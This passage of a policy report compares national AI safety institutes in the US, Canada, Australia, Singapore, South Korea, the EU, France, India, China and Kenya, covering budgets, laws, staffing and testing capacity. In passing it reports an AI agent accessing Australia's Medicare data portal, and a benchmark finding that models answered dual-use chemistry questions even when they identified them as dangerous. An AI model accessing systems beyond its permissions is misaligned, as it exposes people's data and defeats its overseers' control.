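The October plan extended White House control that was already affecting the center's work. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center. Cairncross was also one of the officials who told it to stop publishing in June.

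Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials close to the president could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. A standards agency has some distance from day-to-day politics, and its reputation depends on measuring things accurately. Moving three senior people out of an office this small would also reduce whatever independence it still has.

Others think the move could bring the center more prominence and money. They can point to June, when the center had the technical evidence but little say. Kratsios is also a plausible ally. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he told a House committee in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said experts could easily earn more in private companies and that he wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government.

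So far the evidence supports the critics. During the months of co-management, the center lost a permanent director and stopped publishing reports, and by November it had no more regular funding than before. The hoped-for money and standing could still arrive, and a larger budget and renewed public reports would be a good reason to revise this judgment. More money without reports would strengthen the center but would not address the worry about its independence.

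### What Congress has proposed

The administration asked to raise the center's funding from its current $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The extra money would pay for testing and research on cyber, chemical and biological threats and for studying Chinese models. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by about 14%, so the center was one of the few parts of the agency that the administration wanted to enlarge. Congress was still working on the budget in June.

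Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center into law. At present, a commerce secretary can reorganize it without asking Congress. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

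Obernolte called $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer instead attributes the failure to raise the sum to a House rule that kept the bill under a $20 million ceiling. The cap on experts may matter as much as the money, because a center that cannot hire more experts would have to spend any increase on contractors and equipment.

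The committee gave the center more work by adopting amendments on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and tracking how far AI can carry out AI research by itself. With these duties and only $20 million, the center could have a wider gap between its mandate and its resources than it has now. The bill also calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST. Some members have discussed the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and supercomputers.

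The Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would also have the center license private auditors, which the largest developers would have to hire. But by July, Transformer thought the draft had almost no chance in this Congress, because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would write the center into law and extend NIST's special authority to hire technical experts through 2035, according to the unofficial site congress.wiki. The House bill had gone furthest by the summer but was still waiting for a full House vote. In November the center's funding was still $10 million a year.

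### What the end of public reports conceals

The Journal reported in June that officials had described the halt as a pause while they carried out the executive order. They were worried that models such as Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold methods and some results, but a weaker one to withhold which models the center tested and when, or whether the developer fixed what the testers found. The reports had not resumed by November, five months into the pause.

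Some of the objections came from the president's own party. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role and wanted the agency and the center to work together. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

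The secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside has the access and expertise to correct a mistake. Liu suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities, and their contracts limit outside work, so they would not depend on developers for money. They could check classified tests without publishing them, though this would cause some delay and would not tell the public much.

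One piece of work did appear that autumn, when Scale AI published DualChem on 28 October. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale developed it with the center under an agreement from February 2025. The center chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous.

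DualChem suggests that the center's partnerships are still producing work, and its questions are private, so developers cannot easily train models to pass it. But Scale's staff reported the results, and the agreement was made long before the halt, so DualChem is weak evidence of how many evaluators the center still has or what they are doing.

Developers' safety documents are the other possible source, but so far they have provided little evidence. Transformer found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered, but none from the American center. The center may have found fewer, or the companies may have kept its findings private, as their agreements with it allow.

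## Have the institutes in Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU grown?

Canada has promised its institute more money, and the institute Australia announced is now a working office with some experienced staff. Neither has much testing of its own to show yet. Singapore has helped lead joint tests, but it built its institute from an existing research center, so its skill may predate the institute. South Korea has written its institute's tasks into law. The European Union can now compel developers to hand over information and open their models to inspection, but neither its law nor South Korea's provides the staff needed to carry it out.

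### Canada pays others to do the research

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, first showed interest in an institute at the Bletchley summit. The April 2024 budget set aside C$50 million for it, and it opened that November. Its founding mandate included testing models, but an official told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to examine models before release.

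Canada's institute has three parts, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament. A dedicated office in the innovation department handles policy and international relations. The other two parts are research streams outside that office. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, gives grants to academics, who choose their own questions. The National Research Council (NRC), a federal research agency, runs projects that the government directs.

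*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the government awarded CIFAR C$27 million for an independent research program. If all of that comes from the original C$50 million over five years, C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, remains for the office, the NRC projects and everything else.

In 2025 the CIFAR program spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects, an average of C$200,000 per project. One team is building a system to help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation. Another, at Mila in Montreal, is studying the risks of companion chatbots. Two longer projects deal with synthetic evidence in the courts and with AI models that handle some dialects badly.

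The Vector Institute in Toronto carried out the project closest to an AI safety institute's usual work, a study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Vector is one of three national AI institutes that existed before Canada's safety institute, and its researchers are not the safety institute's staff, so under the rule for judging cases, the study is not evidence that the safety institute does its own testing.

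The grants paid for new projects, so the change was more than a new label for existing work. But they mainly gave existing researchers another source of funds. Such grants are a reasonable way to support science in a country with strong universities. They are less useful in an emergency, because the government cannot order academics with independent grants to drop their work and test a worrying new model.

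### What the Canadian government does itself

The NRC stream is the better candidate for the institute's own technical work. By late 2025 it had 13 projects on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous AI agents. Some develop benchmarks and evaluations for AI models.

There is good reason to credit Canada's safety institute with the NRC's work on benchmarks, though this depends on how one defines the institute. The government chooses the NRC projects under a formal agreement and presents the NRC's research ability as part of the institute's design. Japan's safety institute, by contrast, borrowed results from national research institutes that it could not direct. The Canadian briefing is weak evidence of regular testing, because it does not name a model that the NRC tested or give a result.

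The Canadian institute has also joined tests that others led. It contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the international network's multilingual exercise, which Singapore and Britain led. Few other members could have checked models' answers in those languages, but contributing to another institute's exercise still takes less capacity than designing one. Canada and Australia jointly lead the network's research on AI-generated content, and Canada published a research agenda for it in July 2025.

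The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute refers to "in-house expertise" on its website but does not state how many evaluators it has or how much computing power they can use. It published its first blog post on 8 July 2026, about 20 months after its launch. The post advises evaluators on what to report about their tests so that readers can understand and trust the results. The advice is useful, but the institute would be more persuasive if it published a test that met this standard.

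The Canadian institute's known link to a developer is a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds large language models. The two plan to cooperate on safety research and testing. Cohere is probably easier to recruit than an American company would be, since the Canadian government is promoting it as a national champion.

### A second C$50 million

In June 2026, the Canadian government promised C$50 million to expand the institute so that it can track new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

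This appears to be additional money, because another briefing from the same month, the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on the country's AI advantage, still lists the original C$50 million over five years as the cost of creating the institute. The strategy does not give a period for the new sum. If spent over five years, it would add C$10 million a year, doubling the institute's average annual budget while both sums were being spent.

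The promise of transparent evaluations may matter more than the amount of money, because critics can check whether it is kept and grants to universities would not fully satisfy it. Canada could become a good example of recoupling if the institute uses the money to hire evaluators and publishes their results. If most of the money goes to CIFAR again, the country will get more safety research but the institute will change little.

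Computing power may be harder to get. The strategy describes the country's computing capacity as "nascent" and promises a world-leading supercomputer by 2031. The institute can rent cloud time before then, but it would compete for public machines with researchers and companies that the strategy is also meant to help.

### Canada's response to the incidents of 2026

Canada's most visible moves after the AI incidents of summer 2026 were diplomatic. On 18 September, AI minister Evan Solomon gathered ministers from like-minded countries to discuss cooperation on AI safety. Three days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations. Solomon also said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about creating an AI safety organization, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*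 (2026). In November, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, according to Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The institute's most relevant agreement was with Britain. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) provides for regular exchanges about advanced models' abilities, new risks and evaluation methods, and for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. That could help Canada learn about dangerous models that its own institute has not been able to test.

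The Canadian and British governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Nearly two years after Canada founded its institute, its own government was still presenting testing as a British strength, describing the partnership as a combination of Canadian AI research and British expertise in testing and evaluation. This fits the rest of the evidence, which shows that the Canadian institute has more money and projects than it had at the start but doesn't prove that it has gained real technical capacity.

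A smaller country may be right to specialize. Canada, for example, may add more by studying neglected languages or methods than by repeating every British test. But if its evaluators cannot reproduce a British result, Canada will have to take that result on trust and will have less to offer in exchange for sensitive findings.

### Australia's plan, from the inside

Australia joined the international network in November 2024 but did not announce its own institute until 25 November 2025. Briefings released under freedom-of-information law show in unusual detail what officials intended. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) includes one from the week of the announcement and another from the following February.

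The first briefing shows signs of symbolism. Officials wrote that the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitment to the declarations it had signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. It would come during the country's AI Week, on the same day as an industry event at the National Press Club, and shortly before the network met in San Diego. Some of the institute's functions, including risk monitoring and international engagement, were already partly in place, so the new name would cover some existing work.

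But the same officials also gave priority to recruiting technical experts and planned to buy computer systems for testing. They expected to be testing the most advanced models in-house by 30 April 2026. That deadline was five months away, which suggests the government wanted more than an announcement.

By February the government had funded the plan. The institute would receive A$29.8 million over four years, starting with the 2025–26 financial year, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. It would be a branch of the department's technology policy division, with four teams:

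- one to track AI developments, new risks and harms;
- one to test advanced systems and do safety research;
- one to advise agencies and regulators;
- one to manage requests from the rest of government and follow what regulators do about AI risks.

Only the second team has testing as its main job. The plan gives each team's purpose but not its headcount, because the department redacted the passage about progress so far.

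The February briefing also states that the institute "has no statutory powers" and is not a compliance or enforcement body. But when the government announced the institute, it said the new body would ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The institute can still help with compliance by giving technical evidence to regulators.

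### What was running a year later

Australia's AI Safety Institute began operating on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. That was about a month after the date officials had set for in-house testing. Its head, Kate Conroy, previously led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force.

Senators questioned its budget that month. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that the institute had A$3.5 million for its first financial year, out of a total given at the hearing as A$29.9 million. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why it was getting so much less than its counterparts in Britain and Canada. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that the government had made a "substantial investment" and that the institute was still recruiting and would get stronger.

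Ayres was right that the first year's figure understates the plan. Subtracting it from the total leaves A$26.4 million for the next three years, an average of A$8.8 million a year. The permanent budget of A$7.9 million is about a tenth lower. The institute should have room to grow after its short first year, but it currently has no funding for growth beyond 2029.

Australia's funding is also closer to Canada's than the totals suggest. Canada's first C$50 million works out at C$10 million a year, and more than half of that goes to CIFAR if CIFAR's C$27 million comes out of the same budget. Australia averages about A$7.5 million a year over four years. Depending on how much it pays outside partners, Australia may be spending more on technical work inside government than Canada's original budget allowed, though Canada's new money could reverse that.

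In a July speech published as *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, described the institute as "a national testing capability". He said its team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, and that Professor Paul Salmon was about to start as its head of safety science research. Hiring people with that experience is better evidence of growth than the budget, because they can design tests and train others.

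Charlton also said that Australia's AI Safety Institute was already testing advanced models with technical partners in its first month of operations, which would be a quick start on its core work. But he did not name a model or a partner, or give a result. Nor did he say how much of the testing the partners did, which matters because officials had promised an in-house capability. The institute lists two technical partners on its website: the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and CSIRO, the national science agency. Both have far more technical experience than the institute, which is a new branch of a policy division.

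### Two projects and three joint tests

The clearest example of the Australian institute taking a direct part in technical work is its project on groups of AI agents with the Gradient Institute, a research organization. Tests usually examine one model at a time. But businesses may soon use many agents that negotiate and exchange information, and an error or a malicious instruction could spread between them even if each agent seemed safe alone. Charlton compared this to traffic, where drivers can all follow the rules and still end up in a jam. The two institutes are developing a framework for understanding these risks. The framework could lead to tests later, but it does not itself test any particular model.

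CSIRO leads the other project Charlton described, with support from the institute and British partners. Its researchers are studying how people can supervise and check AI systems as those systems become more capable. Charlton expected results later in 2026. The results would benefit Australian research, but CSIRO should get most of the credit.

The institute's website also lists joint tests that Australia contributed to. These covered methods for testing large models, performance in different languages, and AI agents' vulnerability to data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. The international network published its reports on languages and agents in mid-2025, months before Australia announced its institute. The tests therefore owe little to the institute, but they are evidence of what Australian researchers could already do.

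Australia's institute has made more progress with agreements. It cooperates with developers of advanced models under memoranda of understanding, and in May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. Charlton says these provide shared testing methods, expertise and information about risks. Learning from Britain could save the Australians months of work, but the agreement with Britain cannot guarantee early access to models, which Britain itself briefly lost.

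### A planned build-up and its limits

Australia's institute has gained capacity since November 2025. A year after the announcement, it had a leader, technical staff, a budget and projects. But it is a poor example of a symbolic institute later gaining real capacity, because the government planned and funded the testing team from the start. The months before June look like an ordinary hiring delay.

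The case is stronger if one starts from November 2024, when Australia joined the network without an institute. Membership committed it to very little, but a year later officials cited Australia's international promises as a reason for founding one, and the country eventually hired people to do the work. However, ministers may have already wanted an institute and used the promises only as a convenient justification.

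Australia's institute replaced plans for an AI advisory body that had been expected to develop mandatory rules. In *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), law professor Kimberlee Weatherall welcomed the government's recognition of the risks but called for more ambition. Strengthening the institute's testing team would not fully answer her concern, because the team cannot require companies to fix the problems it finds.

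In November 2026, the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The February briefing had ruled out enforcement as a role for the institute. A regulator might use the institute's evidence and give companies more reason to cooperate with the institute. But it could also compete for the same few specialists, so the proposal is not yet evidence of growth.

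### Singapore gave an old research center a new role

Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. The center was already researching technologies for making digital systems trustworthy, so the institute had researchers from the first day. Araujo and colleagues found that this also makes its growth hard to see, since a project under the new name may continue earlier work.

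According to the Canadian briefing, Singapore and Britain led the multilingual exercise, while Canada contributed languages. An institute leading such a test has to agree on tasks and a common way of judging answers, or comparisons between languages will mean little. Singapore therefore deserves more credit for its technical work than it would for only taking part.

However, leading the exercise does not show that the center has changed, because its researchers may have had the necessary skills before 2024. Evidence of growth would be new evaluators hired for the safety role, or a series of tests unlike the center's earlier research. Without such evidence, it is more accurate to say that Singapore gave its institute's name to an already capable organization than that its symbolic institute became capable.

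### What South Korea's law gives its institute

South Korea also started with an existing organization, opening its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded research body. It then passed the AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026 and gave the institute a legal basis.

Under the Act, the science ministry may run an AI safety institute to protect people from the risks of AI. The institute's tasks include analyzing those risks, studying evaluation methods and criteria, developing safety technology and standards, and cooperating with foreign institutes. It also supports the ministry's work on the safety of very large AI systems. Developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare to respond to incidents, and report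 these steps to the ministry.

These provisions give the institute limited support. The Act allows the ministry to run the institute but does not require it to, and it guarantees no minimum number of evaluators or amount of computing power. The ministry, not the institute, has the power to demand information from companies and investigate them. The institute can supply expertise, but it depends on the ministry to use those powers and share what it learns.

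The law still helps the institute. It lists research on evaluation among the institute's duties, so staff can cite the law when they ask for money. It also gives the ministry a reason to want good evaluators, since officials who receive a developer's safety report need someone who can judge it.

The institute does appear to have technical work of its own, since its staff presented evaluation and red-teaming work at the October 2026 workshop with Japan. But the workshop came only nine months after the law took effect. The staff's skill may well have come from the research institute or from hiring that began in 2024, so the law shouldn't get credit for it.

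### What the EU can demand

The European Commission founded the AI Office in 2024 within its own administration. The EU's AI Act gives the office much stronger legal powers than the other four institutes have. These powers apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

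The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now do the following:

- request documents and other information about a model from its developer, under Article 91;
- evaluate the model, and request access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code, under Article 92;
- ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under Article 93;
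- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101.

A developer can be fined for refusing access as well as for breaking the underlying rules, whereas the arrangements in other countries are voluntary.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Such reporting is still uncommon elsewhere. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

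The AI Office can evaluate a model only if the information it has collected is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Act does not require developers to submit every new model for a government test before release, so the office could have stronger rights than the British institute and still get access to a model later.

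The office's reach also depends on whether companies offer their models in Europe. A company that releases a model only to selected American organizations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, may have no European release for the office to regulate. The law is more useful once a company wants European customers, because refusing the office then becomes expensive.

### Did legal power bring capacity?

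A legal right can give an institute access to developers that funding cannot, but the institute still needs money from the finance ministry for computers and specialists willing to work for government salaries.

The AI Act allows the Commission to make up for a shortage of staff by appointing independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. This is sensible because it lets the EU use people with rare skills whom it could not employ full time, and it could make an investigation possible much sooner. The AI Office could therefore use its strongest powers without building a large team of evaluators. Under the rule for judging cases, an evaluation done entirely by outside experts would be evidence of effective regulation but not of the office's own technical capacity.

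The EU had time to prepare, because the AI Act became law in 2024, two years before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. A known deadline gives managers a strong argument for hiring, and companies facing large fines will challenge weak technical evidence. Both are reasons to expect the AI Office's legal powers to attract evaluators eventually, but the powers are not evidence that it already has staff who can test models. An Article 92 evaluation by the office's own staff would be much better evidence.

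Legal power does not seem necessary for technical capacity, since Britain built the strongest team without it. Canada and Australia also lack such powers, so money and hiring decisions explain more of their difference from Britain than the law does. South Korea's institute had a research organization behind it before it had a statute. The EU's clearest gain so far is the right to demand access, so its legal power probably exceeds its ability to use it.

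There is stronger evidence about these five bodies' funding, laws and agreements than about their evaluators or compute, so the table compares what each started with and its latest sign of technical work.

| | First position | Latest position | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years; no settled testing plan | Another C$50 million promised; 13 NRC projects by late 2025; agreement with Cohere | Good on money, weak on its own testing |
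| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years; testing team planned | Open since June 2026; experienced recruits; agreements with developers | Good on the plan; testing rests on a minister's speech |
| Singapore | Existing university research center | Joint leader of multilingual tests | Fair on skill, weak on growth |
| South Korea | Institute within an existing research body | Tasks set in law; evaluation work presented in October 2026 | Good on the law, weak on growth |
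| EU | Office founded to enforce the AI Act | Can demand information and model access since August 2026 | Good on powers, weak on its own testing |

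## Why have some institutes remained networks or names?

France and India each launched an AI safety institute at the end of January 2025, shortly before a week of AI events in Paris, but neither country gave its institute a substantial staff. France's was an arrangement among four existing public bodies, and India's was to work through universities, companies and other partners. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is made up of research bodies. Kenya had joined the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 without having an institute.

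An institute that has remained a network or a name may have members who already employ good evaluators and need only someone to coordinate them, or it may have nobody, at its center or among its members, who can test an advanced model. One way to find out is to ask who would start testing if a worrying model came out tomorrow, and who could instruct them to.

### France's capacity is in its laboratories

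Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* explains that the French government launched its institute, INESIA, without creating a new entity or giving it legal personality. INESIA therefore cannot employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name, so it has no evaluators of its own. An office of the economy ministry steers it together with the SGDSN, the government's secretariat for defense and national security. Four members do the work: Inria, the national computer science institute; ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; LNE, the national testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government center of expertise on digital regulation.

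The French government openly presented INESIA as a network. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as bringing together existing national bodies. Inria's staff had been working on these subjects with the other three bodies for over a year, under agreements that went back several years. INESIA gave this cooperation a name and a common strategy.

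At least one member has long experience of testing. LNE (2025) reports that it has specialized in measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. Most of that period came before today's large language models, and testing image recognition takes different skills from testing whether a chatbot can help with a cyberattack. But after so many evaluations, LNE knows how to design and repeat a fair test, and ANSSI knows about cyberattacks.

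In September 2026 Inria also launched a €13.5 million research program on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The British institute spends several times that amount in a year. Inria is running the program in its own role as the state's agency for digital research programs, and LaLIST's notice does not mention INESIA.

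France therefore has technical capacity in INESIA's member laboratories but not in INESIA itself. Whether INESIA does its own testing depends on whether the members' staff count as its own, a question that also came up with Canada's National Research Council. The case for counting them is stronger in France, because INESIA consists only of its members. But if they count, INESIA had technical capacity from the start, since LNE's experience is much older than the institute. Either way, France is not an example of recoupling.

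### India has not yet formally constituted its institute

The IndiaAI Mission, a government program launched in March 2024, was to incubate India's institute. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), research bodies and private companies would join a central hub and take on projects. The electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that more than 18,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, were available through the mission. The institute would presumably have to share them with many other users, but it did not obviously lack computing power.

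In May 2025 IndiaAI wrote that India's institute "has been established" and called for partners. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the cells would serve as the institute's "decentralised capacity". Startups, companies, trusts and government agencies could apply as well as universities, so the usual description of the institute as a network of universities is too narrow. The mandate covered Indian tools and benchmarks, guidelines, training and preparing for the next generation of AI, but did not mention testing particular models.

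Officials continued to describe the institute in ways that are hard to reconcile. In early 2026, a paper from PIB, the government's press office, listed it among the new institutions India was establishing. That March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already working to build safety and trust in AI.

Then IndiaAI advertised for a director, with a deadline of 2 June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) lists duties that include finalizing the institute's scope of work, getting the hub-and-spoke arrangement running and recruiting a team of researchers, engineers and policy specialists. The director would also oversee evaluations and red-teaming of AI systems developed and deployed in India, which goes well beyond the 2025 mandate. The institute has probably not been testing models, since it still needs someone to settle its scope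 and hire its team.

The plainest evidence came in October, when Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, told a conference in New Delhi that the mission's Safe and Trusted AI program had 13 projects and that more would follow after the institute's "formal constitution". Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) also quotes Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, who complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". His claim is sweeping, and researchers stand to gain from more research funding, but benchmarks were among the first things the institute was meant to develop.

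Twenty months after its launch, India's institute was still closer to a plan than to a network. India has universities that do AI research and 13 funded projects, so it probably has people who could become evaluators. Unlike France, though, it does not have a set of public laboratories with a record of testing. It also has no working hub that could assign a model to test.

### China and Kenya

There is better evidence of expertise in China's research bodies than in CnAISDA. The World Internet Conference drew on many of these bodies for its 2026 assessment of AI governance. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Tsinghua University, Peking University, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and companies including Alibaba Cloud,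 Baidu and Tencent. CnAISDA is not listed among them, but its members could have taken part under their own names, so its absence is only a hint that the expertise is in the research bodies rather than the association.

The assessment is also weak evidence of testing. To compare models' abilities, the writing group compiled scores from public benchmarks and outside organizations such as Epoch AI. Writing such a survey takes knowledge of the field, but it can be done without running a model. China has strong laboratories and developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, so it very likely has capable evaluators somewhere. But there is no proof that CnAISDA can direct any of them, and work by the Beijing institute should not count as the association's own.

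Kenya is the clearest case of a country that joined the international network without a dedicated AI safety institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reported that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Kenya had by then been a member of the network for months, and it was still a member in 2026. It may since have given the role to an existing office, but its membership doesn't show whether it has.

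There is also little sign of capacity elsewhere in the country. Segun and colleagues describe severe gaps in technical capacity across the continent, where only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The closest equivalents are computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks. They could be a sensible starting point because they already handle urgent technical problems, but testing a model would be new work for most of them.

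### How a body stays thin

The first problem is usually money. An institute without its own budget depends on what its parent or its members can spare, and they have other duties. According to a Sénat budget opinion, for example, the SGDSN told French senators in November 2025 that its pay budget for the year had been too small to cover all its staff. The shortage was not specific to INESIA, but a secretariat that is struggling to pay its existing employees is poorly placed to hire evaluators for a partnership.

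An institute without its own payroll has to borrow people. An evaluator at LNE answers to LNE's managers, who decide on promotions and can move that person to a paying client's project. In India's design, a professor who runs a cell would still have students to teach and papers to write. Japan's institute has the same problem with officials on loan. Borrowed staff can do excellent work, but they usually have to follow their employer's priorities when those conflict with the institute's.

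Limits on government pay make it harder to replace borrowed staff with permanent staff. The best evidence comes from Japan, whose institute struggled with civil service pay limits, and from Britain, whose institute pays above the usual scale. For India and France, this is an inference. India's decision to hire its director on contract could help if it lets the government pay more than the usual scale, but a short contract also leaves the director in a weak position to build an organization.

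An institute with few evaluators has little to offer a developer. A government with a leading AI company on its territory can at least call in the company's managers, while Kenya and India would have to ask companies based in the United States or China. Those companies gain little from sharing an unreleased model with an office that may not be able to test it. INESIA also cannot sign an access agreement itself, so a developer would need to sign with a ministry or one of the members, and would want to know which of the others could see the model.

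The lack of a domestic developer only partly explains why some institutes have remained networks or names. China has several developers and France has Mistral, yet both countries have coordinating bodies instead of a single well-staffed institute. Singapore has helped lead joint tests without a leading developer of its own, and any institute can test open-weight models without permission. The lack of a domestic developer can therefore explain why an institute has no early access to models, but having no budget and no organization to employ staff better explains why it does no testing at all.

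International recognition does little to break this cycle, because a member of the network can attend meetings, sign joint guidance and receive other institutes' advice even if it hires no evaluators. A finance ministry that already has these benefits may reasonably ask what another million dollars would add. This cannot explain India or China, which are not among the network's ten members. India got its recognition at home, where a government magazine could present the institute as an achievement before it had a director.

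Each shortage also makes the others harder to fix. An institute with no results has a weak case for a budget, and without a budget it cannot hire the people who would produce results. A director with a settled mandate can break this cycle by asking for money and choosing a first test. India's government launched its institute and invited partners before it advertised for a director.

### The case for staying small

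A government with little money may be right not to copy Britain. The British institute's cyber tests of a widely used American model are informative wherever people use that model. A Kenyan team that repeated them would use scarce money and engineers to get an answer that was already available. France can defend spending less on different grounds, because it already had a testing laboratory and a cybersecurity agency, and a new institute would have had to recruit from them.

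Countries also face different risks. In September 2026 officials at India's IT ministry saw no reason to slow the country's AI work, because it focused on applications, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They were concerned about safety but pointed out that there was already a duty to report incidents to the authorities. If most of the danger comes from how hospitals, banks and ministries use AI, a country may gain more from good regulators in those fields than from a laboratory that tests unreleased models. Before India had an institute, Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, sketched a distinctively Indian one after discussions with people in industry and government.

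Segun and colleagues give the fullest account of how AI risks differ in African countries. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. In Ethiopia, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech inflamed the conflict in Tigray. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to produce comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. None of this required a frontier model. Evaluators testing for these risks need people who speak the local languages and understand the politics, and such people are easier to find in Nairobi than in London.

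### An institute for a continent

Segun and colleagues still want a single African AI Safety Institute, rather than for African countries to settle for institutes with little technical capacity. They also call for policies that put the rights of the most vulnerable people first, public education about AI, an early warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, and an annual forum under the African Union.

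Pooling resources would help with several of the problems above. Fifty governments that could each afford one evaluator could together pay for a proper team, and a developer that ignored one small market might cooperate with a body that represented a continent. The benchmarks would also be useful elsewhere, since they would test models in languages that most institutes cannot check. African evaluators could offer this testing in exchange for other institutes' findings.

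Independence is also part of the argument for a continental institute. Segun and colleagues observe that Africa's dealings with AI often go through foreign companies, citing Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in data centers there. They also worry about how African governments use AI. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared the state would use such systems against its critics. A national institute would find it awkward to investigate a system that its own police had bought. A continental one would be somewhat more independent, though the same governments would fund it.

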